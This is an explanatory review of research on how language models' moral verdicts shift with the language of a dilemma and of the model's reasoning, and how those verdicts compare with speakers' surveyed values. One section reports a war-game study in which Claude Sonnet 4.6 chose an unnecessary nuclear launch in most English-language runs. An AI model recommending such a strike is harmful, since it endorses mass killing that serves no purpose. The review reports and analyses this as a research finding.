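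Hindi speakers could also paraphrase one carefully checked Hindi version of each dilemma, to separate the effect of translation errors from that of harmless rewording. If the verdicts differ more across the independent translations than across these paraphrases, the excess comes from translation.

Errors that every translator makes would still look like an effect of language. To detect them, researchers could collect half of the dilemmas in Hindi and half in English, then translate each half into the other language. If a model is really more lenient in Hindi, that should show on both halves. If translation causes the leniency, the model should be more lenient on the translated version, which is the English one for dilemmas that began in Hindi.

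## Does the language of the question or of the reasoning move the verdict?

Even a perfect translation would not show why a verdict changed. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model given a dilemma translated into Hindi may also reason in Hindi. Its verdict could change because it interpreted the Hindi story differently, or because it weighed the same facts differently when reasoning in Hindi.

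Most researchers change the language of the question and the language of the reasoning at once. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, translated the dilemma, the ethical policy and the instructions. Separating the two effects requires mismatched conditions, such as an English story that the model has to reason about in Chinese.

### Crossing the two languages

Li and colleagues had nine reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, judge every story four times, once for each combination of story language and reasoning language (English or Chinese). To set the reasoning language, the researchers told each model that it was a native speaker who "thinks exclusively" in that language and had to write everything in it.

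The researchers used 847 Reddit disputes originally in English and 1,048 dilemmas originally in Chinese. They took the Chinese dilemmas from CMoralEval and rewrote them as first-person stories to match the Reddit posts. Language models translated each set into the other language.

The table illustrates the calculation with the share of dilemmas of Chinese origin in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, blamed the narrator.

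| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40.4% | 32.5% |
| Story in Chinese | 37.8% | 31.4% |

Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowered the share by 7.9 points for English stories and 6.4 points for Chinese ones, an average effect of about 7.2 points. Switching the story to Chinese lowered it by 2.6 points with English reasoning and 1.1 points with Chinese reasoning, an average effect of about 1.9 points. Li and colleagues ignore the direction of each change when averaging because they want to know how sensitive a model is.

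Changing the reasoning language had about twice the effect of changing the input language. Across the nine models, the reasoning language moved the share by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit disputes and 6.9 on the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 3.5 and 3.3 for the input language. Reasoning in Chinese usually made the models more lenient.

### Larger shifts but no more reversals

The factor of two applies to the overall share of "wrong" verdicts, not to how often individual verdicts change. On the Reddit disputes, changing only the story's language reversed an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts (16.1%) than changing the reasoning language (13.1%).

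These results are compatible because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the overall share of verdicts that blame the narrator. When the reasoning switched to Chinese, about two thirds of the reversals went from blaming the narrator to excusing them. With 18 reversals in 100 stories, that is 12 toward excusing and six toward blaming, a net change of six. Reversals caused by the story's language were more evenly split. The reasoning language mainly changes how strict a model is, while the story's language changes at least as many verdicts but has less effect on overall strictness.

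Li and colleagues also divide the number of reversals caused by the reasoning language by the number caused by the story's language, and call a model balanced if this ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. All nine models were balanced on the Reddit disputes. On the Chinese dilemmas, Claude, Grok, GLM and GPT-OSS fell below 0.8, meaning that the story's language caused more reversals than the reasoning language. A standard test, which compares all-English with all-Chinese conditions, would miss this difference between the two sets of stories.

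The 44% depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.8. GLM counts as changing because its ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73, while DeepSeek counts as stable although its ratio fell further, from 1.13 to 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.85, only two models would change category. Claude's drop from 1.00 to 0.59 is the clearest case.

One of the reversed verdicts concerns a woman who has taken in her sister's family after they lost their apartment to medical debt. She asks her sister and brother-in-law to stop showering together because it makes her husband uncomfortable. With everything in English, the model blamed her for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. With everything in Chinese, it excused her, reasoning that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can cause awkwardness "in Chinese family culture". Li and colleagues chose this case for its large shift. The question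 and the reasoning also changed language together, so the case can't show which change reversed the verdict.

### Translation, role-play and other explanations

The best argument that translation doesn't cause the reasoning effect is that when a model reasons about an original English Reddit post, first in English and then in Chinese, neither condition uses a translated story. A bad translation can still distort the effect of the story's language. If it adds reversals and shifts there, the effect of the reasoning language exceeds that of the story's language by more than the measured difference.

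The translations changed more than the language. The researchers asked for cultural adaptation where appropriate, and in one story YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app, and a text message became a WeChat link. A model that judges such a story by Chinese norms may be responding to the new setting.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Reddit disputes with eight of the models, using Google Translate for the translations. The reasoning language again had the larger average effect, 7.8 points compared with 3.4 for the question language. But that gap comes entirely from three models, DeepSeek, Ernie and Nemotron. For the other five, both effects average 3.3 points. Blame fell by 2.6 points from the all-English to the all-Chinese condition with Google's translations, and by 5.6 points with the original ones. The difference between those two drops isn't statistically significant,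 but the result doesn't rule out an effect of the translator.

A more serious problem is that the instruction to reason in a language also assigns the model the role of a native speaker. When Baidu's Ernie 4.5 was given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, it always reasoned in Chinese, even when told to reason in English. Yet it blamed the narrator in 43.6% of the dilemmas when told to reason in English and in 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The 12-point gap must therefore have a cause other than the language of its reasoning, such as the assigned role. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the effect of the reasoning language was about 1.5 times that of the question's language.

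The researchers tried to remove the role by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. Reversals became 12% to 33% less common. With only 30 stories, that is about four fewer reversals for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, too few to be conclusive. The Chinese reasoning also had about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese needs fewer characters for the same content, but the models may also have deliberated less.

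Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed the reasoning language without giving the model a role. They kept the question and answer in English and steered the reasoning into another language by supplying the first few words in that language. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 15 times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that differed in substance rose from 29% with English reasoning to an average of 36% with other languages. The reasoning language alone can therefore affect what a model says, but more varied answers to open-ended questions don't necessarily mean a different moral verdict.

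Language can also affect answers when a model writes no reasoning. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and never generates text. They gave it a values questionnaire and described the respondent as either Saudi or American. The answers for the two descriptions differed less in Arabic than in English, mainly because of the language of the questions rather than that of the description.

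### Nuclear war games in Japanese

A second experiment with crossed languages found a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a war game. The country is already winning, and its opponent can't retaliate. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory but is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the scenario 30 times in each condition and chose to launch at these rates:

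| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning language has an effect of 65 points by Li and colleagues' formula, and the input language has an effect of 22 points. Translation of the scenario can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the English text was the same in both cases.

However, the instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate in the English games by 53 points, from 40% without any instruction about reasoning to 93%. The requested reply also listed the chosen action before the reasoning, so if the model followed that order, the visible Japanese text justified a choice it had already made. Touchent acknowledges that a model may reason privately in a different language before it writes anything visible.

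Five of the nine models in the wider study launched in most games regardless of language. Four of these almost always launched, so language could change little. As with closely balanced dilemmas, language had its largest effects where models' decisions were already mixed.

### People judging in a foreign language

Bilingual people's moral choices can shift when they use a foreign language, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a heavy man in front of it. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives. The researchers randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel to their native language or a foreign one. In their native language, 20% said they would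 push the man, compared with 33% in a foreign language.

A second experiment, with 725 participants, found a larger gap, from 18% in the native language to 44% in the foreign one. It also tested two other explanations. One was that people answer more randomly in a foreign language, which would move their choices towards 50% on any dilemma. But when they could save the five by pulling a switch, 81% chose to do so in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

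To test whether each language evokes the values of its culture, Costa and colleagues questioned both native English speakers who knew Spanish and native Spanish speakers who knew English. Both groups were more willing to push the man when using their foreign language, so the effect depended on whether the language was foreign rather than on which language it was. Among the English speakers, 40% would push him in Spanish and 18% in English. Among the Spanish speakers, 47% would do so in English and 19% in Spanish.

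Costa and colleagues favour the usual explanation, that weaker emotions leave more room for weighing outcomes. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that using a foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas but changed judgments only in the footbridge one. They also found that the weaker emotions didn't account for this change, and suggest instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to access.

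Later research found a smaller and less general effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 papers with 9,672 participants and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations. The shift was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, and there was no reliable effect for less personal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) found inconsistent results across two preregistered studies. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas but found fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient speakers. *Meanness trumps language* reports no effect of language in people who had been bilingual from an early age.

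#### Why the comparison with models is loose

Li and colleagues compare their results to the human effect, which they describe as a shift towards leniency. But being willing to push a man off a bridge is different from excusing someone else's behaviour. Li and colleagues also mostly use stories about everyday disputes, and Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect in people for judgments of that kind.

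A model has no obvious equivalent of a native language with stronger emotional associations, though English might be the closest thing for most models because it dominates their training text. On the Chinese dilemmas, reasoning in Chinese made eight of the nine models more lenient, including all four from Chinese developers. If using a foreign language were the cause, those four might be expected to react differently, so this looks more like an effect of Chinese, or of the Chinese role. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the Chinese developers' models may also have learned mostly from English. Li and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, so they can't tell whether Hindi or Arabic would have the same effect.

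The human experiments also don't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning's language, because Costa and colleagues' participants read the dilemma in the assigned language and presumably thought about it in that language too.

### Which language models reason in

Open models usually reason in English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that several models almost always wrote their reasoning in English when answering mathematics and general knowledge questions, even when the final answer was in the language of the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found the same default, and that models often ignored instructions to reason in another language. Supplying the first words of the reasoning in that language made them switch,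 but often lowered their accuracy.

That loss of accuracy gives developers a reason to keep the default. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, models were at least as accurate when told to reason in English as when they reasoned in the local language. The advantage of English was largest in low-resource languages and smaller for the leading models.

The default isn't universal. In *HealMed* (2026), the visible reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, was in English for all seven Thai questions but in Japanese for seven of nine Japanese ones. Developers can also train a model to keep to one language. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Mistral rewarded Magistral, one of Li and colleagues' nine models, for doing so.

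There is less evidence about moral dilemmas. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, trained small models to reason about dilemmas in the user's language, across six languages. The training raised the share of Qwen3-4B's reasoning in that language by an average of 62 percentage points, so the average share was at most 38% before.

### How English reasoning can look like agreement

A model that always reasons in English can look more consistent across languages than one that reasons in each user's language, even if its values are no more unified. In the results above, GLM blamed the narrator in 40.4% of the Chinese dilemmas when everything was in English and in 31.4% when everything was in Chinese, a gap of 9 points. If it had also reasoned in English when the stories were in Chinese, the gap would have been 2.6 points. A researcher who saw only the smaller gap might conclude that GLM had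 nearly the same values in both languages, even though the model hadn't changed.

GLM reversed its verdicts almost as often when only the story's language changed (11.8%) as when the language of its reasoning changed too (13.2%). Reasoning in English can therefore remove most of the difference in strictness between two languages while leaving most of the disagreement on particular stories.

This could create a misleading trend with scale. If the larger models in a comparison reason in English and the smaller ones answer directly or reason in the user's language, value profiles will appear to converge across languages as models get larger. The cause would be the difference in how the models reason, not their size or a more unified set of values.

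A defender of the convergence view could argue that a model that always reasons in English has one set of values in practice, since every user gets verdicts based on the same reasoning. But that consistency lasts only while the model keeps reasoning in English. If a developer rewarded it for reasoning in the user's language, so that users could follow it, the differences might return. Turning reasoning off might also bring them back, although in Didenko and colleagues' English and Russian value scenarios, models made the same choice with and without reasoning 90% to 97% of the time.

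Models can also reach the same answer through different reasoning in different languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared models' written reasoning in 21 pairs of languages. When the final answers agreed, the steps or their order differed more between languages than between rewordings of the question in one language.

Researchers could test whether scale unifies a model's values by running every size of one model family under three conditions: reasoning in English, reasoning in the language of the question, and answering without reasoning. Xu and Zhang's method would let them set the reasoning language without assigning the model a role. If agreement between languages rises with size in all three conditions, the values are converging. If it rises only when the larger models are free to choose their reasoning language, and they choose English, the increase comes from that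 choice.

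## Do the verdicts in each language match the values of its speakers?

If a model excuses something in Hindi that it condemns in English, the difference may reflect something it learned about Hindi speakers, or it may be a mistake. Comparing the model's verdicts with the speakers' own views helps to distinguish the two explanations. On the multitude view, Hindi verdicts should follow Hindi speakers' views. Verdicts that result from errors of comprehension, translation or readout should not follow the views of any group.

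To match the values of Hindi speakers in particular, a model's Hindi answers have to be closer to those speakers' answers than its English answers are. A close match alone doesn't show this, because people everywhere agree about many things and a model can resemble Hindi speakers just by resembling people in general. Suppose 62% of Hindi speakers answer yes to a survey question, and a model answers no in English and yes in Hindi. Its distance from the speakers falls from 0.62 to 0.38. On another question with the same split, it might switch from yes to no and move 0.24 further away. If such switches cancel out over many questions, the language is changing the model's answers without bringing them closer to the speakers' answers overall.

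### A language is not a culture

Most researchers take their data on what people think from the World Values Survey, which has used a standard questionnaire to interview representative national samples in almost 120 societies, over seven waves since 1981. Data collection for the eighth wave began only in January 2024, according to the European University Institute's data guide *World Values Survey*, so comparisons with current models still mostly use answers from 2017 to 2022.

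The survey sorts people by country, but a chatbot user may reveal only a language. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) states the usual working assumption that a language can stand for its dominant culture, and describes the limits of that assumption. French text from France gets more attention than French text from Senegal, and Egyptians may post their opinions online in English. Jin and colleagues list French as a main language of Belgium, Benin and Canada.

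*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Researchers still use language as a proxy for these circumstances because every question is written in some language, while people often leave out the other details. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) avoids the problem by defining cultures by region and working only in English, partly because a model's weak ability in a language can hide how well its values fit the culture.

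### Changing the language without getting closer

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, 2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. In one condition, they changed only the language. In another, they asked the model to predict how a person from a named country, such as Jordan, would answer. The table shows how far the answers moved from the model's English ones and how much closer they came to those of the matching group of people. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means the answers moved away from the group's.

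| | Change in answers, language only | Movement towards speakers, language only | Movement towards speakers, predicting for a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language altered every model's answers, but brought only Gemini's closer to the speakers' values, and only slightly. All four models did better when they were asked to make a prediction about a named country. They evidently contain information about people there, mainly about religion, gender roles and work, that changing the language alone doesn't bring out. This counts against the idea that different verdicts in different languages express cultural knowledge.

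A much larger test on political topics points the same way. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote passages in favour, passages against and neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the model's own two sides. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. (Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The rest was variation among neutral passages by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic.)

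The pattern across languages was similar in all 11 models. This could be because each language's text carries its speakers' views, or because every model received the same translated prompts, with the same quirks of wording. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match beyond chance between the positions and cultural values, although a test with 16 languages could easily miss a moderate match. Farid and colleagues report that the link between moral values and a model's decisions varies by language and only partly follows known cultural patterns.

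### Thirteen questions of right and wrong

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, made this comparison for moral questions. They asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that is now out of date, how justifiable 13 actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The questions came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in their official wording, so the study used almost no machine translation. The model answered each question ten times in each language. To score a country, they weighted the answers in each language by its share of the survey interviews there. For Nigeria, the English answers make up 55% of the score, the Hausa answers 28%, and the Yoruba answers most of the rest.

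The answers varied by language, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. To find out whether the model preserved the differences *between* countries, Vicario and colleagues computed the distance between every two countries twice, from people's answers and from the model's. With aᵢ and bᵢ as the two countries' scores on question i, and n questions, the distance is

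d = √[Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n]

The model tended to shrink the distances between "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and the rest of the world. Distances within each group grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

That exception is unavoidable because the surveys used only Spanish in twelve Latin American countries and territories, so the model gives all twelve the same score however much their people differ. The shrinking distance between WEIRD and other countries is harder to dismiss, because most of those pairs don't share a language.

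The results differed sharply by topic:

| Topic | Actions | GPT-4o mini compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Claiming benefits without entitlement, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Stricter almost everywhere, with little difference between countries |
| Personal and bioethical | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the views of WEIRD countries in every language |
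| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, mixed within them |
| Political violence | A single question | Generally more accepting, with larger differences between countries |

Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves on the personal questions. In their results section, they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but in their discussion they say it moves towards the WEIRD countries, where people accept these behaviours more. The discussion is probably right, since answers that cluster around those of the more accepting countries should usually be more accepting than opinion elsewhere.

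The model's strictness on civic rules may come partly from averaging, as with GPT-4o mini's trolley verdicts, because a model that always gives the most common answer still differs from the average answer when people disagree. The researchers also sorted the questions into topics by how the gaps between model and people varied across countries, which guaranteed some contrast between topics. Neither point explains why the model varied so much on political violence, which people in nearly every country reject. The researchers suggest that the model may interpret the term differently in different languages.

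### What people in five countries prefer

Survey answers about bribery or abortion may be a poor guide to which chatbot replies people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people about the replies directly. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, and chose among four replies to each. Two replies leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary reply of Llama 3.3 70B. Professional translators prepared the French, Hindi, Italian and Portuguese versions.

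Most of the requests used the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which are traditional versus secular values and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Twenty-one models then answered the same requests in all five languages, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced reply. It judged the prepared replies correctly 80% to 91% of the time.

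In English, nearly all the models leaned secular and self-expressive. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. But in Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

A model's more traditional verdicts in Hindi don't match what Indian participants chose, though they could be mistaken for knowledge of Indian culture. In all five countries, people's preferences spread widely around a roughly balanced centre, and the countries hardly differed. A model that becomes more traditional in Hindi may move closer to the average Indian, but it also moves closer to the average American by about the same amount.

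Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to write an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia. The English version praises inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi one lists free access, accuracy and saving time. The Hindi text is plainer rather than more traditional, so the difference may come from the small model's limited Hindi rather than from the values of Hindi speakers.

Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range of values covered by the models' English answers. That figure excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary reply. Americans chose that reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants in every country saw versions of the same reply, so these percentages give a rough idea of how well one answer serves everyone. Indians chose it least often, though they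 may have disliked its style or translation more than its values.

### Does better language ability bring closer values?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared improvement through larger size within a model family with improvement through successive commercial releases. For size, they used Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the OLMo 2 models, with 7 to 32 billion. For commercial releases, they used OpenAI's turbo series. The languages were Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. All nine models are now out of date.

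Rystrøm and colleagues asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. Another model labelled each reply as for, against or neither. The score was the share in favour among replies that took a side, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers then correlated the scores over many topics with the share of real people in favour, and called the result cultural alignment.

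Their regression asks whether models that do better on multilingual benchmarks also come closer to local values:

alignment = model's baseline + β₁ × self-consistency + β₂ × multilingual ability

Self-consistency measures how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same topic again. It has to be in the equation because random variation lowers any correlation, so a steadier model would look better aligned even if its values hadn't changed. The effect of ability, β₂, can differ for each family and language:

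| | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI turbo | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

In the Gemma family, models with better multilingual ability matched speakers' values more closely in all four languages. In OpenAI's series, models with better multilingual ability showed no detectable improvement in Danish or Dutch and a worse match in English and Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that ability helps up to a threshold, perhaps because the model learns to follow instructions, after which the preferences of developers and the people who rate answers matter more. That fits the table, but each coefficient rests on only about three models, since there are nine models in three families. Self-consistency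 had a large effect everywhere, with coefficients from 0.41 to 0.72.

They also tested whether models were closer to American values than to local ones. In English (where "local" means the other English-speaking countries) and Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American values, compared with only one in Danish and none in Dutch. They think models learn a more uniform picture of speakers' values from a language spoken mainly in one country.

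This is some evidence for the multitude view, but it lacks a control. Danes and the Dutch rank high on both secular and self-expressive values, and Zhang and colleagues found that models lean toward those values anyway. A model might therefore be closer to Danes than to Americans even when it answers in English. Within each model family, the American bias did not change consistently from one version to the next.

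### Traces of weak institutions

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the best evidence that languages carry something of their speakers' experience. Dodging taxes is plainly wrong where courts and tax offices work well, but people may come to see it as a reasonable adaptation where officials steal the revenue. If they write about it that way for long enough, a model trained on their language could learn the attitude.

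Powdthavee tested nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with very little public corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a great deal. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3, rated how acceptable various actions were from 1 to 5. In the first study, the stories stated the institutional setting explicitly, and the ratings differed between languages no more for stories about institutions than for private dilemmas.

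In a second study, Powdthavee presented the institutional stories in two versions, an explicit one that stated an institution had failed and an ambiguous one that left this unstated. Powdthavee then measured the standard deviation of each story's average ratings across the nine languages. Ratings varied significantly more for the ambiguous stories than for private dilemmas about deception or loyalty (p = 0.007), but not for the explicit stories (p = 0.142). The models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali on ambiguous stories about officials who extort money and organisations that betray their members.

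Powdthavee proposes that explicit words such as "bribe" set off a response that instruction tuning has made uniform in every language. Without those words, the model's answers can reflect what it learned from each language's text. Labat and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models agree on sexist hiring but not on whether work should come first.

The evidence for the central contrast is weaker. Powdthavee preregistered the prediction that ambiguous stories would vary more than explicit ones, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.086). The design may also have exaggerated the difference. Each ambiguous story had one translation per language, while the explicit and private ones had two. Averaging two translations smooths out oddities of wording, so the ambiguous stories would probably vary more even if nothing else differed.

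The differences also did not clearly follow the quality of institutions. For all 36 pairs of languages, Powdthavee correlated the gap in ratings with the gap in scores for corruption, rule of law and press freedom, then shuffled the languages many times to see how large a correlation chance would produce. For ambiguous stories the correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.206). It rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033) without Chinese, where Powdthavee suspects that Western-leaning tuning and political censorship distort the answers. But Powdthavee decided to drop Chinese only after seeing the results, and describes the finding as a hypothesis for a new study.

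Hindi and Thai don't fit the explanation well either. Hindi was consistently the most permissive language on the institutional stories, although Bengali has the worst corruption score. Thai was fairly permissive on ambiguous stories but much stricter on explicit ones, a reversal no other language showed. The effects are also small. In the first study, the prompt's language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings. A governance index also measures the conditions people live under, not what they think is right, so even a strong correlation would be indirect evidence that the verdicts match speakers' values.

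### Should a verdict depend on the language?

People disagree about whether verdicts should match local values at all. One side holds that the answer shouldn't depend on the language of the question. If a woman asks in Hindi and then in English whether she must give up her job to nurse her father, her situation hasn't changed. A model that changes its verdict is inferring her values from her language, which is poor evidence of them. Zhang and colleagues found that people in one country disagree widely about which replies they want. Matching the national average would therefore give many users an opinion they don't share, and those who dissent from their own community would be served worst.

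Some local majorities also hold views that few developers would want a model to repeat. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for teaching models the values of different countries, includes arguments that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women if a survey respondent holds those views. It leaves it to others to decide how to handle such values. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow human aspirations instead of human flaws, proposes a minimum set of values that applies everywhere.

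Critics of consistency reply that a model giving the same verdict in every language still favors some people's values. If models lean secular and self-expressive in most languages, consistency means giving that outlook to people who never chose it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that building one moral doctrine into a global system reproduces "cultural hegemony at scale". Vicario and colleagues add that a model whose positions differ from those of the population could shift public opinion. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of saying that men should protect women, which people in one culture may hear as discrimination and people in another as chivalry.

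This position does not require moral relativism, though the two are often confused. Relativism is the theory that the truth of a moral judgment depends on a culture's standards or a person's attitudes, and *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports the common criticism that it offers no way to decide between conflicting moral systems. A person who wants verdicts to vary can instead hold the same principle everywhere, such as that citizens owe taxes to a government that spends them on the public, and judge tax evasion differently under an honest government and a corrupt one because the facts differ.

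Both sides can accept that facts matter in such cases, so they are closer than they seem. They disagree about whether the language of a question is a good enough clue to the facts. *Position* discusses a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country. The model has to assume some legal system, and it can use the user's location, the earlier conversation and the language, but it is best to ask. In the tax question, a model that asked where the user lived could give different answers to a Spanish speaker in Madrid and one in Caracas, and could give each of them the same answer if they switched to English.

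### Consensus and legitimate disagreement

Chen and colleagues take a middle position in their instructions to X-Value's annotators. Annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional, then whether it is a matter of consensus or pluralism. On a consensus issue, one position has broad support in law, science or ethical convention. An answer must keep to that position, and it fails if it makes excuses for misconduct. On a pluralism issue, an answer must respect local law and sensibilities, include the main viewpoints and avoid pushing one of them.

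It is hard to decide which issues belong where. Chen and colleagues define consensus within a region as well as globally, so a country where nearly everyone condemns homosexuality could count as having a consensus on it, even though the world does not. *Positive Alignment* would rely on values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily safety and the ability to form relationships and make one's own choices. That narrows the problem, but people who share those values can still disagree about abortion or euthanasia.

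People who hold these positions disagree about whether it would be good for verdicts to converge as models grow. For those who want the same verdict in every language, convergence is progress only if that verdict is sound. If it is wrong, the model makes the same mistake in every language, and comparing its answers across languages no longer reveals the mistake.

People who want models to respect local values would, in principle, see it as a loss if verdicts converged across languages. But they have little reason to defend the current differences, since most don't bring a model closer to the values of the language's speakers. They would want larger models to match local values better, but Rystrøm and colleagues found no reliable trend of this kind.

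According to the middle position, verdicts on bribery should converge across languages. On abortion, larger models should give the same fair account of the arguments in every language, explain the local law, and leave the verdict to the user. Most measures of cross-lingual consistency would not capture that improvement because they exclude replies that take no side.

By this standard, GPT-4o mini had a mixed record in Vicario and colleagues' test. Its uniform strictness on bribery and tax fraud fits the middle position, but its equally uniform verdicts on abortion and euthanasia do not.
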